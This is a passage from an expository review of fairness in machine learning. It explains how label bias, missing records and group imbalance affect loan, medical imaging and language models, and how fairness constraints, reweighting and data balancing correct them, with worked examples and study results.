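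The theorem also doesn't specify how many records a bank needs. In a simulation from *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022), a model with only seven parameters needed about 30,000 training examples to match the right rule closely at every level of bias.

### Choosing a constraint to suit the bias

Other constraints recover the right rule under one type of bias but not the other. The table gives the true accuracy of the model each method would choose in the example, for group A, group B and everyone.

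| Training method | Repayers missing (A / B / all) | Repayers listed as defaulters (A / B / all) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% / 50% / 72.5% | 80% / 50% / 72.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 80% / 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% / 80% |
| Equalized odds | 80% / 80% / 80% | 66.7% / 80% / 70% |
| Demographic parity | 80% / 71.4% / 77.9% | 80% / 80% / 80% |

Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among defaulters, so it fails when some recorded defaulters are really repayers. The right rule approves 47% of group B's recorded defaulters (420 of 900) but only 20% of group A's, which violates the constraint. The best rule that satisfies the constraint keeps the right rule for group B and approves 47% of the defaulters in group A too, so overall accuracy is lower than with no constraint. When repayers are missing from the data rather than mislabeled, the recorded defaulters are all real, and equalized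 odds works as well as equal opportunity.

Demographic parity depends on the number of people in each group, so it fails when some of them are missing from the data. The right rule approves half of all applicants in B but only 180 (30%) of the 600 who remain in the records. To reach group A's 50%, the model must approve people in B who will probably default. The resulting model still does better than one trained in the ordinary way, because approving too many people in B is a smaller error here than refusing all of them.

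Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity has similar problems under label bias, but their worked example involves missing cases rather than changed labels. Changing a label does not remove an applicant, so in the loan example the right rule still approves half of each group. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, analysed lenders and employers that accept everyone above a cutoff score. They proved that if a past decision-maker has mislabelled qualified members of the disadvantaged group, a policy that satisfies demographic parity or equal opportunity on the faulty data also satisfies it in reality. This does not hold for equal false positive rates or equalized odds. Other data faults, such as scores that understate the disadvantaged group's ability, preserve a different set of measures.

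Sharma and Deshpande go further and give conditions under which demographic parity recovers the right rule even when cases are missing. Blum and Stangl's counterexample, in which half of B's positive cases are missing and there is no noise, meets those conditions. The results therefore conflict as stated, probably because Sharma and Deshpande's formula treats the mix of applicants as unchanged when cases are missing. A bank that has kept every application could keep the mix unchanged by checking parity over all applicants, including those absent from its training data.

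Liao and Naghizadeh also point out that a fairness constraint gives a lender more reason to fix errors in group B's data. Without a constraint, those errors do not affect decisions about group A, so a lender with few applicants from B loses little by ignoring them. A constraint ties the two groups' cutoffs together, so errors in B's data can also worsen decisions about A, as they did with equalized odds above.

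### Reweighting

A bank can also correct its records by reweighting them. If β is 0.2, only one in five of group B's repayers remains in the records, so the bank gives each of them a weight of 5. Among the people the right rule approves, the 80 repayers then count as 400, against 100 defaulters. Among the people it refuses, the 20 repayers count as 100, against 400 defaulters. These weighted counts match the original numbers, and ordinary training on them finds the right rule. If the bank assumes that the groups have equal base rates, it can work out β by choosing the weight that gives B the same ratio of repayers to defaulters as A.

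The same procedure works for label bias, although it doesn't restore the original numbers. Group B has 100 recorded repayers and 900 recorded defaulters, so each recorded repayer gets a weight of 9 to match group A's even split. Among the people who should be approved, the 80 recorded repayers then count as 720, against 420 defaulters. Among the others, the 20 recorded repayers count as 180, against 480 defaulters. The weighted majority therefore gives the correct decision for both kinds of applicant.

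Reweighting can fail when both biases occur together. Blum and Stangl give an example with no noise in which a quarter of each group is positive. Suppose B has 200 repayers and 600 defaulters, but two thirds of the defaulters are missing from the records and half the repayers are listed as defaulters. The records then show 100 repayers and 300 defaulters. A quarter of B appears to repay, exactly as in A, so reweighting changes nothing. But the people who should be approved now consist of 100 recorded repayers and 100 recorded defaulters, so approving them and refusing them give the same training error. If slightly more than half the repayers are mislabelled, refusing everyone in B gives the lower error even on the reweighted data. Equal opportunity still recovers the right rule, because the repayers still recorded as such are a random sample of all repayers.

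A wrong guess about the type of bias can have the same result. Suppose the bank learns from an outside source that its records show only one in five of B's repayers. It assumes the others are missing and gives each recorded repayer a weight of 5, but its staff had listed the others as defaulters. The 80 recorded repayers then count as 400, against 420 recorded defaulters, so the model still refuses everyone.

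### Jiang and Nachum's weights

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, derive weights from a different account of how labels become biased. They imagine a labeller who tries to be accurate but is prejudiced. In their model, the biased labels are as close as possible to the true ones while still having a certain amount of unfairness, expressed as a violation of a measure such as demographic parity. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ.

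This assumption gives an exact formula. If c(x, y) describes how giving label y to a person with characteristics x affects the fairness measure, then

true probability of y ∝ biased probability of y × e^(λ c(x, y)),

where λ is a single unknown number that reflects the strength of the bias. With several protected groups there is one such number for each. For demographic parity, the formula says that the labeller has divided the odds of a positive label by the same factor for every member of the group.

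Suppose the labeller divides one group's odds of a positive label by 3. An applicant in that group with a 60% chance of repaying has odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 0.5 to 1, so only a third of such applicants are recorded as repaying. Jiang and Nachum's method gives the group's positive records a weight of 3/4 and its negative records a weight of 1/4. The weighted ratio of positives to negatives is then 1/3 × 3/4 to 2/3 × 1/4, which is again 1.5 to 1.

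The bank doesn't know λ, so the method finds it by trial. It trains a model, measures how far the group's approval rate falls below the overall rate, increases λ a little if there is a shortfall, and retrains with the new weights. This works with any training procedure that accepts weights. The method leaves the labels unchanged, which Jiang and Nachum consider legally safer because a court might regard changed labels as falsified data. They prove that, with the correct λ and a sufficiently flexible model, the predictions approach the true probabilities as the number of examples grows.

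Jiang and Nachum compared their method with two others, one that adjusts a finished model's outputs and one that adds a penalty during training. They used five standard datasets, covering bank marketing, crime rates in US communities, reoffending, German credit and income. Across 20 combinations of dataset and fairness measure, their method had the smallest fairness violation in 15, but its error rate was higher than the unconstrained model's in all 20. On the income data, the violation of equal opportunity fell from 0.120 to 0.009 while error rose only from 14.2% to 14.5%. On the crime data, nearly eliminating the violation of demographic parity raised error from 11.6% to 30.1%.

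These error rates are measured against the recorded labels, which the method assumes are biased, so they cannot show whether true accuracy rose or fell. To test that, Jiang and Nachum took images of handwritten digits with known labels, changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2", and measured accuracy against the correct labels. An ordinary model reached 88.2% accuracy, two rival methods 89.8% and 94.1%, and the reweighted model 96.2%. Training on the correct labels gave 97.9%. Jiang and Nachum supplied their method with one helpful fact, that about 10% of the images really are 2s. The experiment has no groups of people, so it shows that reweighting can undo label errors but not that it can reduce a gap between groups.

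A lender would need similar information, because the method assumes that the true labels satisfy whichever fairness measure the developer picks. Choosing demographic parity means assuming that the groups really do repay at the same rate, and that the labels are wrong rather than that cases are missing. In the loan example with mislabelled repayers, any ratio of weights between 5.25 and 24 makes the model approve the right half of group B, and the method stops there because the approval rates match. With missing repayers, the right rule approves only 30% of B's records. The method would treat the gap in approval rates as remaining bias and keep raising the ratio until, at 20, the model began to approve people it should refuse.

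*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) also aims for a model that predicts as well as if its developers had measured its errors on unbiased data, but it allows for biased variables as well as biased labels.

### When the groups really differ

A constraint can recover the right rule only if that rule satisfies the constraint, so Blum and Stangl assume equal base rates across groups. They defend this assumption for some settings, such as alleged crimes that occur at similar rates in different groups but lead to very different arrest rates. The assumption is harder to defend for loans, where the groups may differ in income and savings.

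In a variant of the loan example, the right rule approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, with noise still at 20%. The base rates are now 68% and 50%. The right rule approves 94% of repayers in A and 80% in B, so it violates equal opportunity even on perfect data. If 80% of B's repayers are missing from the training data, as before, training under equal opportunity still finds the right rule for B. But to lower the approval rate among A's repayers to 80%, it refuses 15% of the people in A whom it should approve. Accuracy in A falls from 80% to 72.8%. Overall accuracy is 74.6%, compared with 72.5% from ordinary training and 80% from the right rule.

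Reweighting works better on this example. The bank wrongly assumes that 68% of group B repays and gives B's repayers a weight of 10.6, about twice the correct weight. Any weight between 1.25 and 20 leads to the right rule, so the mistake does no harm. But the example has only two kinds of applicant in each group, with repayment chances of 80% and 20%. Real applicants' chances fall everywhere in between, and with twice the correct weight the model would wrongly approve people in B whose chance of repaying was between about 32% and 50%.

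Unequal noise causes a similar problem. Suppose the right rule approves half of each group and is wrong about 10% of people in A and 30% in B. The base rates are then equal, but the rule approves 90% of A's repayers and 70% of B's. Chen and colleagues showed that no model can offset this difference in noise without adding error. Sharma and Deshpande extend the recovery theorem to noise that varies from person to person, but the theorem still requires the right rule to satisfy equal opportunity, which a difference in noise between groups can prevent.

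They also consider populations with many close calls. Under the same conditions as before, a model that may abstain, passing uncertain cases to a human, can match the best abstaining rule on the cases that rule decides. Another of their theorems applies to any kind of model, but only if positive and negative cases from B remain in the records at nearly the same rate. In one illustration, the two rates must be within about 5% of each other. The loan example, which loses 80% of repayers and no defaulters, is far outside that range.

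### When the mix of groups changes

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, study a simpler distortion, in which the training data contain the wrong proportion of each group. Within each group, any rule has the same error rate in the data as in the population. They ask when requiring equal error rates across groups will improve accuracy in the population.

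Whether requiring equal error rates improves accuracy depends on each group's true share of the population. Suppose ordinary training gives error rates of 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority, and the best rule with equal rates gives 18% for both. The two rules are equally accurate if the majority is 60% of the population, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18. If the majority is larger, requiring equal rates reduces accuracy. If it is only half the population, requiring equal rates cuts overall error from 20% to 18%. Slight under-representation in the training data is therefore not enough for the constraint to improve accuracy.

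Maity and colleagues then consider constraints within each true outcome, such as equalized odds, and assume that the best rule for the population satisfies them. They split the distortion in the data into a part that the constraint cancels completely, however large it is, and a part that must be small enough for the best rule to remain best despite it. Equalized odds completely cancels a distortion that changes which groups the positive and negative cases come from but not the overall share of positive cases. In the loan example, missing repayers lower that share from 50% to 44%, so recovering the best rule also depends on the remaining distortion being small. If it is too large, the constraint can reduce accuracy even though the best rule is fair, as in the example with 40% noise.

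They tested the idea on US data about whether defendants reoffend, with four groups defined by sex and race. One test set had the same mix of groups as the training data, and the other had equal numbers from each group. On the balanced set, a model trained under equalized odds was 65.2% accurate, compared with 63.4% for one without a tight constraint. On the set that matched the training data, the constrained model was less accurate, at 66.0% compared with 66.8%. A developer who used only that set would have seen a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. However, the balanced set corrects only the mix of groups, not any errors in the recorded outcomes.

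### When the bias depends on the person

Blum and Stangl's argument requires the positive cases that remain in the data to be a random sample of all positive cases in the group. This is unlikely if a bank has outcomes only for people it lent to, because it chose them based on their characteristics. Kallus and Zhou (2018) show in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that a model can satisfy a fairness constraint on such data and still be unfair to the people it is used on.

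Suppose a bank lent freely to group A but accepted applicants from group B only if they had high credit scores. B has 500 applicants who would have repaid, and the bank lent to the 250 with the highest scores. A new model that satisfies equal opportunity on the bank's records might approve 80% of recorded repayers in each group. In B that is 200 people, or only 40% of the 500 who would have repaid. The constraint appears to hold, but the model repeats the old discrimination. Kallus and Zhou prove that the remaining unfairness falls on whichever group the past decision-makers gave less benefit of the doubt.

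A bank that has records only of the applicants it accepted can weight each record by how much more common that kind of person is among all applicants than in the records. This requires information about all applicants, but not the outcomes of those the bank rejected. The method also assumes that past decisions depended only on variables the bank recorded. It cannot help with kinds of people the bank never accepted, because there are no records of them to weight.

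Kallus and Zhou applied the weights to records of people the New York police had stopped and searched. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and set its thresholds so that it wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the records. They then reweighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct. The model would still have wrongly targeted 11% of innocent white people, but 14% of Black, 15% of Black Hispanic and 20% of white Hispanic people. Equalized odds narrowed the range to between 15% and 22%. The reweighted figures are estimates, because the police have no search results for people they did not stop. They depend on the assumption that people of the same race in the same precinct are otherwise similar whether or not the police stopped them.

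### When nobody knows the form of the bias

All these corrections require the developer to know something about how the data went wrong. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, ask what any method can guarantee without such knowledge. They assume an adversary who gains control of each record with probability α and can replace it with anything. The adversary knows the whole population and the learning method.

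Their proof constructs two populations that differ only in a few rare kinds of people. A rule that is accurate and fair in one is less accurate and less fair in the other. The adversary uses the records it controls to make the two populations produce identical data. The populations then cannot be told apart from the data, so any method, however many records it has, must do badly at least half the time in at least one of them.

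The damage to fairness grows as the smaller group shrinks. If P is that group's share of the population, the excess gap in approval rates can be at least

α / (2P(1 − P)(1 − α)),

up to a maximum of 100 points. With 1% of the records under the adversary's control, this is 2 points when the groups are the same size, about 6 points when the smaller group is 10% of the population, and 26 points when it is 2%. The excess error is only about 1 point in each case. For equal opportunity, the damage depends on how rare positive cases from the smaller group are.

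Konstantinov and Lampert also describe two learning methods whose worst-case losses, given enough data, are within a constant factor of these limits, so the limits cannot be much worse than stated. The results show only that such populations exist, not that a typical bank faces one, and ordinary recording mistakes are rarely as damaging as an adversary's changes. In another of their constructions, the adversary can cause any learning method to produce a model that is as accurate as possible but has an unnecessary gap in approval rates, which a bank that monitored only its error rate would not notice. The gap is at least 5 percentage points when the adversary controls 1% of the records and the smaller group is 10% of the population.

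## Experiments that change each group's share of the training data

Researchers can test the theory without collecting new data. They take a large dataset, set some records aside for testing, draw training sets of a chosen size and group mix from the rest, and retrain the model on each. All the examples come from the same source, so these experiments show what extra data can do under favourable conditions. A bank that bought records from another lender might gain less.

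### More examples for every group

Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In the first, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model, which did not use sex as a variable, missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. It wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3% of the other women and 11.1% of the other men.

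As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, both kinds of error became rarer and the false negative gap shrank by 40%. Fairness and accuracy both improved in this measurement, but nobody with 32,561 records available would train a model on only 1,000. Estimates for larger datasets are extrapolated from the fitted learning curves, which level off at gaps of about 4 points for false negatives and 8 for false positives. With the full dataset, the gaps were 6 and 7.8 points. More census records would therefore probably leave the false positive gap unchanged and reduce the false negative gap by about 2 points, which is less than the 6-point margin of error on the women's false negative rate.

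Much of the remaining gap came from executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample. Among them, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and only 15.7% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the census variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might help, but they did not test this.

The second task was to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital, using clinical notes on 25,879 adults at a Boston hospital. Error rates fell in all five ethnic groups as the training set grew, but only some of the gaps between groups narrowed. A group's size was a poor predictor of its error rate. Hispanic patients, about 3% of the total, had the lowest error rate, while White patients, about 71%, were in the middle. Among patients whose notes dealt with cancer, error rates ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients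 to 30% for those recorded as "Other", and larger training sets did not reliably reduce them. For these patients, Chen and colleagues recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead.

The third task was to predict star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, of which only 18% were about books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. According to the fitted curves, unlimited data would reduce these errors to 0.0013 and 0.0011, nearly eliminating the gap. This forecast is weak because errors that low would mean that a review's text almost perfectly determines its star rating, which is hard to believe.

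They also measured the effect of adding data for only one group. They fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books started above the error for men's and ended far below it, so equal numbers of reviews did not produce equal errors. The design left most of the reviews of men's books unused, so it shows that a developer can change the gap between the groups' errors but provides little evidence about overall accuracy.

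### A fixed number of examples, divided differently

For each of five datasets, Rolf and colleagues kept the size of the training set constant and varied only one group's share of it, from 0% to 100%.

| Data | Prediction | Groups | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Moves by air or by land | Animals, vehicles | 10,000 |
| Skin images | Malignant or benign | Patients 55 and over, under 55 | 4,092 |
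| Book reviews | Star rating | History, fantasy | 50,000 |
| Online courses | Earns a certificate | Secondary education or less, more than secondary | 3,897 |
| US census | Income above $50,000 | Women, men | 10,771 |

Population loss was nearly flat across the middle range of mixes. It rose sharply only towards the extremes, for instance when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the photographs, or when older patients supplied less than 20% of the skin images. Individual groups' losses could still change considerably within that middle range.

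If a sample has almost nobody from one group, adding people from that group can both improve overall accuracy and narrow the accuracy gap between the groups. When neither group's share is very small, the same change mostly shifts error from one group to the other. Overall accuracy then varies little with the mix, so a developer can choose the fairer mix with almost no loss in accuracy on average, though one group may still do worse.

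Reweighting was a less dependable substitute for changing the groups' shares of the data. Giving more weight to the scarcer group had little effect on the course and census data and made the book review model worse. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to minimise the loss of the worst-performing group, beat reweighting on both image tasks. It also lowered population loss in some of the most unbalanced samples. Both methods helped most when one group was very scarce, and their advantage shrank once the sample had a good mix of groups.

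The pilot experiment mentioned earlier tested whether a developer can use a small sample to decide which mix to collect. Rolf and colleagues drew 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitted their scaling law, and calculated the mix that should give the lowest loss for the worse-served genre. They then drew new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews with that mix, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. On average, the calculated mix gave the worse-served genre a lower loss than an equal split or a sample that mirrored the population, and it did not raise population loss.

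The individual recommendations became more erratic as the new training set grew. For 5,000 reviews, all ten pilots recommended taking 4% or less from one genre. The highest recommendation rose to 14% for 20,000 reviews and 82% for 40,000. A developer could probably trust such a forecast for a purchase about as large as the pilot, but would do better to refit the law before buying eight times as much.

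Rolf and colleagues also found a case in which more data worsened performance. Of their 16,965 training images of skin lesions, 7,401 came from one study, SONIC, and all of those showed benign lesions. On images from the other studies, AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one) was 0.890 with SONIC in the training data and 0.905 without it. The scaling law cannot produce this result because it assumes that a larger training set never worsens performance.

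### Which groups benefit from a larger share

Most such studies split each dataset into groups in only one or two ways, which is too few to show why some groups gain from a larger share and others do not. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* compares up to 11 ways of splitting each of its real datasets, which cover chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. The researchers trained a model on a random sample and then fine-tuned it on training sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. For each split, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against share.

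The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that a group's accuracy was about 14 points higher when all the fine-tuning data came from that group than when none did. The table shows some of the slopes, in points, from runs that fine-tuned the whole model.

| How the researchers split the data | Chest X-rays | Skin images | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (for comparison) | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
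| Sex of the patient, or whether the comment mentions gender | 0.4 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Race of the patient, or whether the comment mentions race | −0.3 | – | 3.7 |
| Whether the comment mentions sexual orientation | – | – | 9.4 |
| Camera angle | 3.4 | – | – |
| Collection the image came from | – | 12.9 | – |

Sex made almost no difference for X-rays but a clear one for skin images, so these figures don't support a general rule about demographic groups. Scarcity did not predict the benefit either. Patients with support devices such as tubes or pacemakers made up less than a fifth of the initial X-ray sample, yet extra images of them brought almost no improvement. The researchers also conclude that poor initial performance is not a reliable guide to which groups will benefit, but their figures are more mixed. In the X-ray and comment data, groups on which the initial model did worse tended to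 gain more (correlations of 0.52 and 0.93), while the skin images showed no such pattern.

Their explanation is the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer makes the decision from that list. If X-rays of men and women with the same diagnosis have similar representations, a last layer that has learned from men will also work for women, and increasing women's share of the training data will help little. If the representations differ, the last layer needs examples of both.

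The paper measures the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It compares only people with the same true outcome. The theorem concerns two models that share the same representations and differ in the mix of groups used to train the last layer. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each outcome, then for either group

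change in group accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

Each model's accuracy on a group can differ from its overall accuracy by at most ε. If ε is 0.02 and the two models' overall accuracies differ by 0.5 percentage points, their accuracies on either group can differ by at most 4.5 percentage points.

The theorem guarantees that the mix hardly matters when separation is small, but not that it matters when separation is large. The bound is also loose. Most of the calculated limits lay between 0 and 25 points, while the actual slopes for X-rays were all below 4, and for the skin images even random splits gave limits above 50. The calculated limits are also not strict guarantees, because the researchers measured distance separately for each number in the representations and averaged the results, which can understate the distance between whole representations.

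The stronger support is empirical. Groups with greater separation were more sensitive to their share of the training data. The correlation between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model or trained it from scratch. In a test with coloured digits, a model that sorted odd numbers from even ones worked on a colour it had not seen in fine-tuning but not on unseen digits. The researchers also penalised separation during the initial training of an X-ray model. This reduced separation by 13% and the average slope from 1 point to zero, but overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. Forcing groups to look alike can therefore remove a model's sensitivity to its training mix by making the model less accurate.

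A case study applied the idea to two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. The paper calls both vision-language models, although the developers of the second trained it on images alone. The researchers measured separation in each model and found it greatest for features of the imaging, such as camera angle, and smaller for age, ethnicity and sex. They correctly predicted that balancing camera angles would matter more than balancing sexes. Balancing camera angles raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. A hospital could measure separation in the same way before deciding which images to collect.

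"Race" here means white or non-white, and a null result for such a coarse split could hide differences between smaller groups. The paper also warns that organisations could misuse its findings to avoid investing in data on marginalised people.

### Why studies of balancing disagree

Balancing can give a model more examples of a group whose pattern it has not learned, which is the effect the slopes above measure. It can also remove a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but is not a sound basis for the decision. The studies with the best results for balancing mostly concern shortcuts.

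Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) used four standard benchmarks in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. In one, the model predicts whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. In the training data, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can do well by treating men as not blond. The researchers defined groups by outcome and attribute together, in this case hair colour and sex. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs, and the researchers discarded photographs until all four groups were that size. Sex then no longer predicted hair colour in the training data, and worst-group accuracy rose by 6 points even though the model trained on only 3% of the photographs.

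| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Equal-sized groups | Robust optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Birds on land or water backgrounds | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| Toxic online comments | 61.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Logical relations between sentences | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Balancing the groups helped little on the sentence pairs. The shortcut there is a word such as "no" or "never", which appears in only 7% of pairs, and making the groups equal meant keeping about 9,000 of 206,000 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing this data cancelled the benefit of removing such a mild shortcut. They compared only worst-group accuracy, so their results do not establish a gain in overall accuracy. They also chose each model's settings using a validation set that records the group of every example.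 When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by about 10 points with equal-sized groups and 16 with ordinary training.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves the surprising result that discarding data can lower a linear classifier's worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

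Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested when balancing removes a shortcut. They added red or blue noise to images of digits so that the colour usually indicated whether the digit was above or below 5. They tested the models on images in which colour and digit were unrelated. Balancing raised overall accuracy from 71.7% to 88.0% and worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%.

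The result did not hold after small changes to this design. When there was a second shortcut (a green cross whose position was also correlated with the answer), balancing the colours left worst-group accuracy at 55.5%. When the colour depended on the combination of digit and group, worst-group accuracy was zero.

Balancing can also leave a model less accurate than it could be when the input causes the outcome. In Schrouff and colleagues' example, a model predicts from a product review's text whether readers will find it helpful, and an artificial marker in the text acts as the shortcut. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9% and overall accuracy from 55.8% to 58.3% on data without the shortcut. But the balanced model was still not the best possible, because breaking the link between the marker and helpfulness also distorted the link between the text and helpfulness. In such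 cases, Schrouff and colleagues recommend using a penalty during training without balancing first.

Most cases in which increasing a group's share had no effect or did harm come from medical imaging. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, trained models to detect diseases in two public collections of chest X-rays, using training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% female. The share of women affected the results for some diseases but often did not determine which sex the models did better on. For collapsed lungs, the model did better on men in one collection even when trained only on women, and the pattern reversed in the other.

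A common explanation for the gaps between the sexes is that breast tissue obscures the lungs and makes women's images harder to read. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower part of every image, and the gaps remained. They also found large gaps for collapsed lungs only when they tested on one of the two collections, regardless of which one they trained on, which suggests that something in the test data causes them. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes a plausible cause. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and models are less likely to report the disease when no drain is visible. The models therefore do badly on patients who have the disease but no drain, and on those who have a drain but no longer have the disease. If the sexes differ in how often they fall into these categories, there will be a gap that more images of women cannot close.

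Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, trained models to outline organs in abdominal CT scans of one sex and tested them on both. In one dataset, models trained only on women scored about 6% lower on men's kidneys than models trained on men. In the other dataset, models trained only on men were slightly better at outlining women's left kidneys than models trained on women. Čevora and colleagues suspect that variety in the training data matters more than sex itself. In the first dataset, for example, men's kidneys varied more in size (a standard deviation of 80 ml, compared with 69 ml for women's), so training on men may prepare a model for a wider range of patients. They did not test this by varying kidney size directly.

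Some groups may be harder to predict. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of breast density, which can make cancer harder to detect in some groups of women than in others. A 2025 study by Claucich and colleagues, cited in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, attributes the failure of equal shares to such differences in difficulty. This fits the theory, in which a larger share reduces variance but not noise.

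### Language and speech models

Work from 2026 extends these mixed results to newer kinds of model. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of data methods for large language models, calls balanced data a prerequisite for equitable models, which is too strong as a general rule. *FairLLaVA* (2026) examined assistants that interpret medical images and found that, in one chest X-ray dataset, they almost always did best on Black patients, who had fewer than half as many images as White patients, the largest racial group. The study did not vary the groups' shares, but it shows again that the number of examples from each group does not reveal which group a model serves worst.

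*AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) presents a method that finds clusters of text examples that are both under-represented and hard for the model, then has a language model write more like them. The method improved results for the worst-performing groups without needing group labels. Because the new examples are synthetic, this is weaker evidence about the effect of collecting real ones.

*Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026) reports a test that can separate noise from a model's failure to learn a group's pattern. The researchers trained small classifiers to recognise speech sounds from the representations inside larger speech models, using either a balanced set of speakers or speakers from a single group. The balanced set was almost always best overall. Training on one sex helped that sex and hurt the other. Training only on children helped nobody,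 including children, and the researchers attribute this to the greater variability of children's speech. If the models had represented children's speech consistently but differently from other speech, classifiers trained on children should have done better on them. Training on a single dialect helped its speakers slightly, and only in some models.

Outside researchers can rarely run such experiments on the largest commercial language models because they cannot see or change the training mix. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as sources of text in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages. Results differed between the models and between the languages. Hausa has international news services such as BBC Hausa, while Fongbe has very little text online, so the amount of training data is a likely cause.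 But neither company discloses how much of its training data is in each language, so the researchers could not test this explanation. They suggest repeating the comparison on open models with documented training data.

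## Experiments that add known bias to data and then correct it

Changing each group's share of a dataset cannot show whether its labels are right. Researchers who study faulty records usually add the errors themselves. They treat a dataset's labels as correct, set part of the data aside for testing and add errors to the rest, for instance by changing a fifth of one group's positive labels to negative. They train one model on the damaged records and another on the same records after a correction. Because they know what they changed, they can measure how much of the damage the correction undoes, which a bank can seldom do with errors in its own files.

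The researchers must also decide whether to corrupt the test labels in the same way or leave them clean, and this choice can reverse the result.

### The same two models, scored twice

In the earlier example with 4,000 loan applicants, the records listed 80% of group B's repayers as defaulters. Ordinary training produced a model that refused everyone in group B, while training with an equal opportunity constraint produced the correct rule.

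| Test labels | Ordinary training | Equal opportunity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged like the training data | 82.5% | 74.0% | −8.5 points |
| Clean | 72.5% | 80.0% | +7.5 points |

The two models disagree only about the 500 people in group B whom the right rule approves. Of these, 400 repay, so on the clean labels the fairer model is correct for 400 and the ordinary one for 100. The damaged labels list only 80 of them as repayers, so on those labels the fairer model is correct for 80 and the ordinary one for 420. A researcher who tested on the damaged labels would therefore report a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, when the clean labels would show a gain in both.

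Ordinary training goes wrong in this example only if the records mislabel more than 37.5% of group B's repayers, because otherwise most of the 500 still appear as repayers. A much milder bias would change the decision for some real applicants, since many have close to an even chance of repaying.

### Joint gains on simulated clean labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, pointed out that fairness researchers blame biased labels for unfair models, then measure accuracy against the same labels. To avoid this inconsistency, Wick and colleagues built two kinds of data. One was artificial, with variables and true labels unrelated to group membership. The other came from COMPAS, a set of records on defendants in one Florida county, named after software that scores their risk of reoffending. They treated the recorded outcome, whether a person reoffended within two years,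 as the truth and generated biased labels from it. Because base rates differ between groups in COMPAS, they also made a test set with equal rates.

Wick and colleagues measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates, which is 1 under demographic parity, and accuracy by the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The fairer models scored worse than ordinary training against the biased COMPAS labels but better against the clean labels, and their lead on the clean labels grew as the researchers changed more labels.

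That result came from test data with equal base rates. With the real difference in base rates left in place, enforcing fairness lowered accuracy when the added bias was small and raised it only when the bias was large. Enforcing demographic parity itself lowers accuracy when base rates differ, so it gives a net gain only if the label bias lowers accuracy more.

In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues held label bias at 20% and made positive cases from the disadvantaged group increasingly scarce in the training data but not the test data. Ordinary training became unfair to that group, while reweighting and a fairness penalty computed on the training records overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. All three methods lost accuracy.

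Only one method stayed close to parity and kept its accuracy. It computed the penalty on a large pool of unlabelled data from people who had not passed through the faulty selection. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper (2019) called the assumption that the unlabelled data are fair a critical limitation. The conference accepted the paper for its ideas (2019), although the reviewers remained dissatisfied with the experiments.

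### What reweighting can undo

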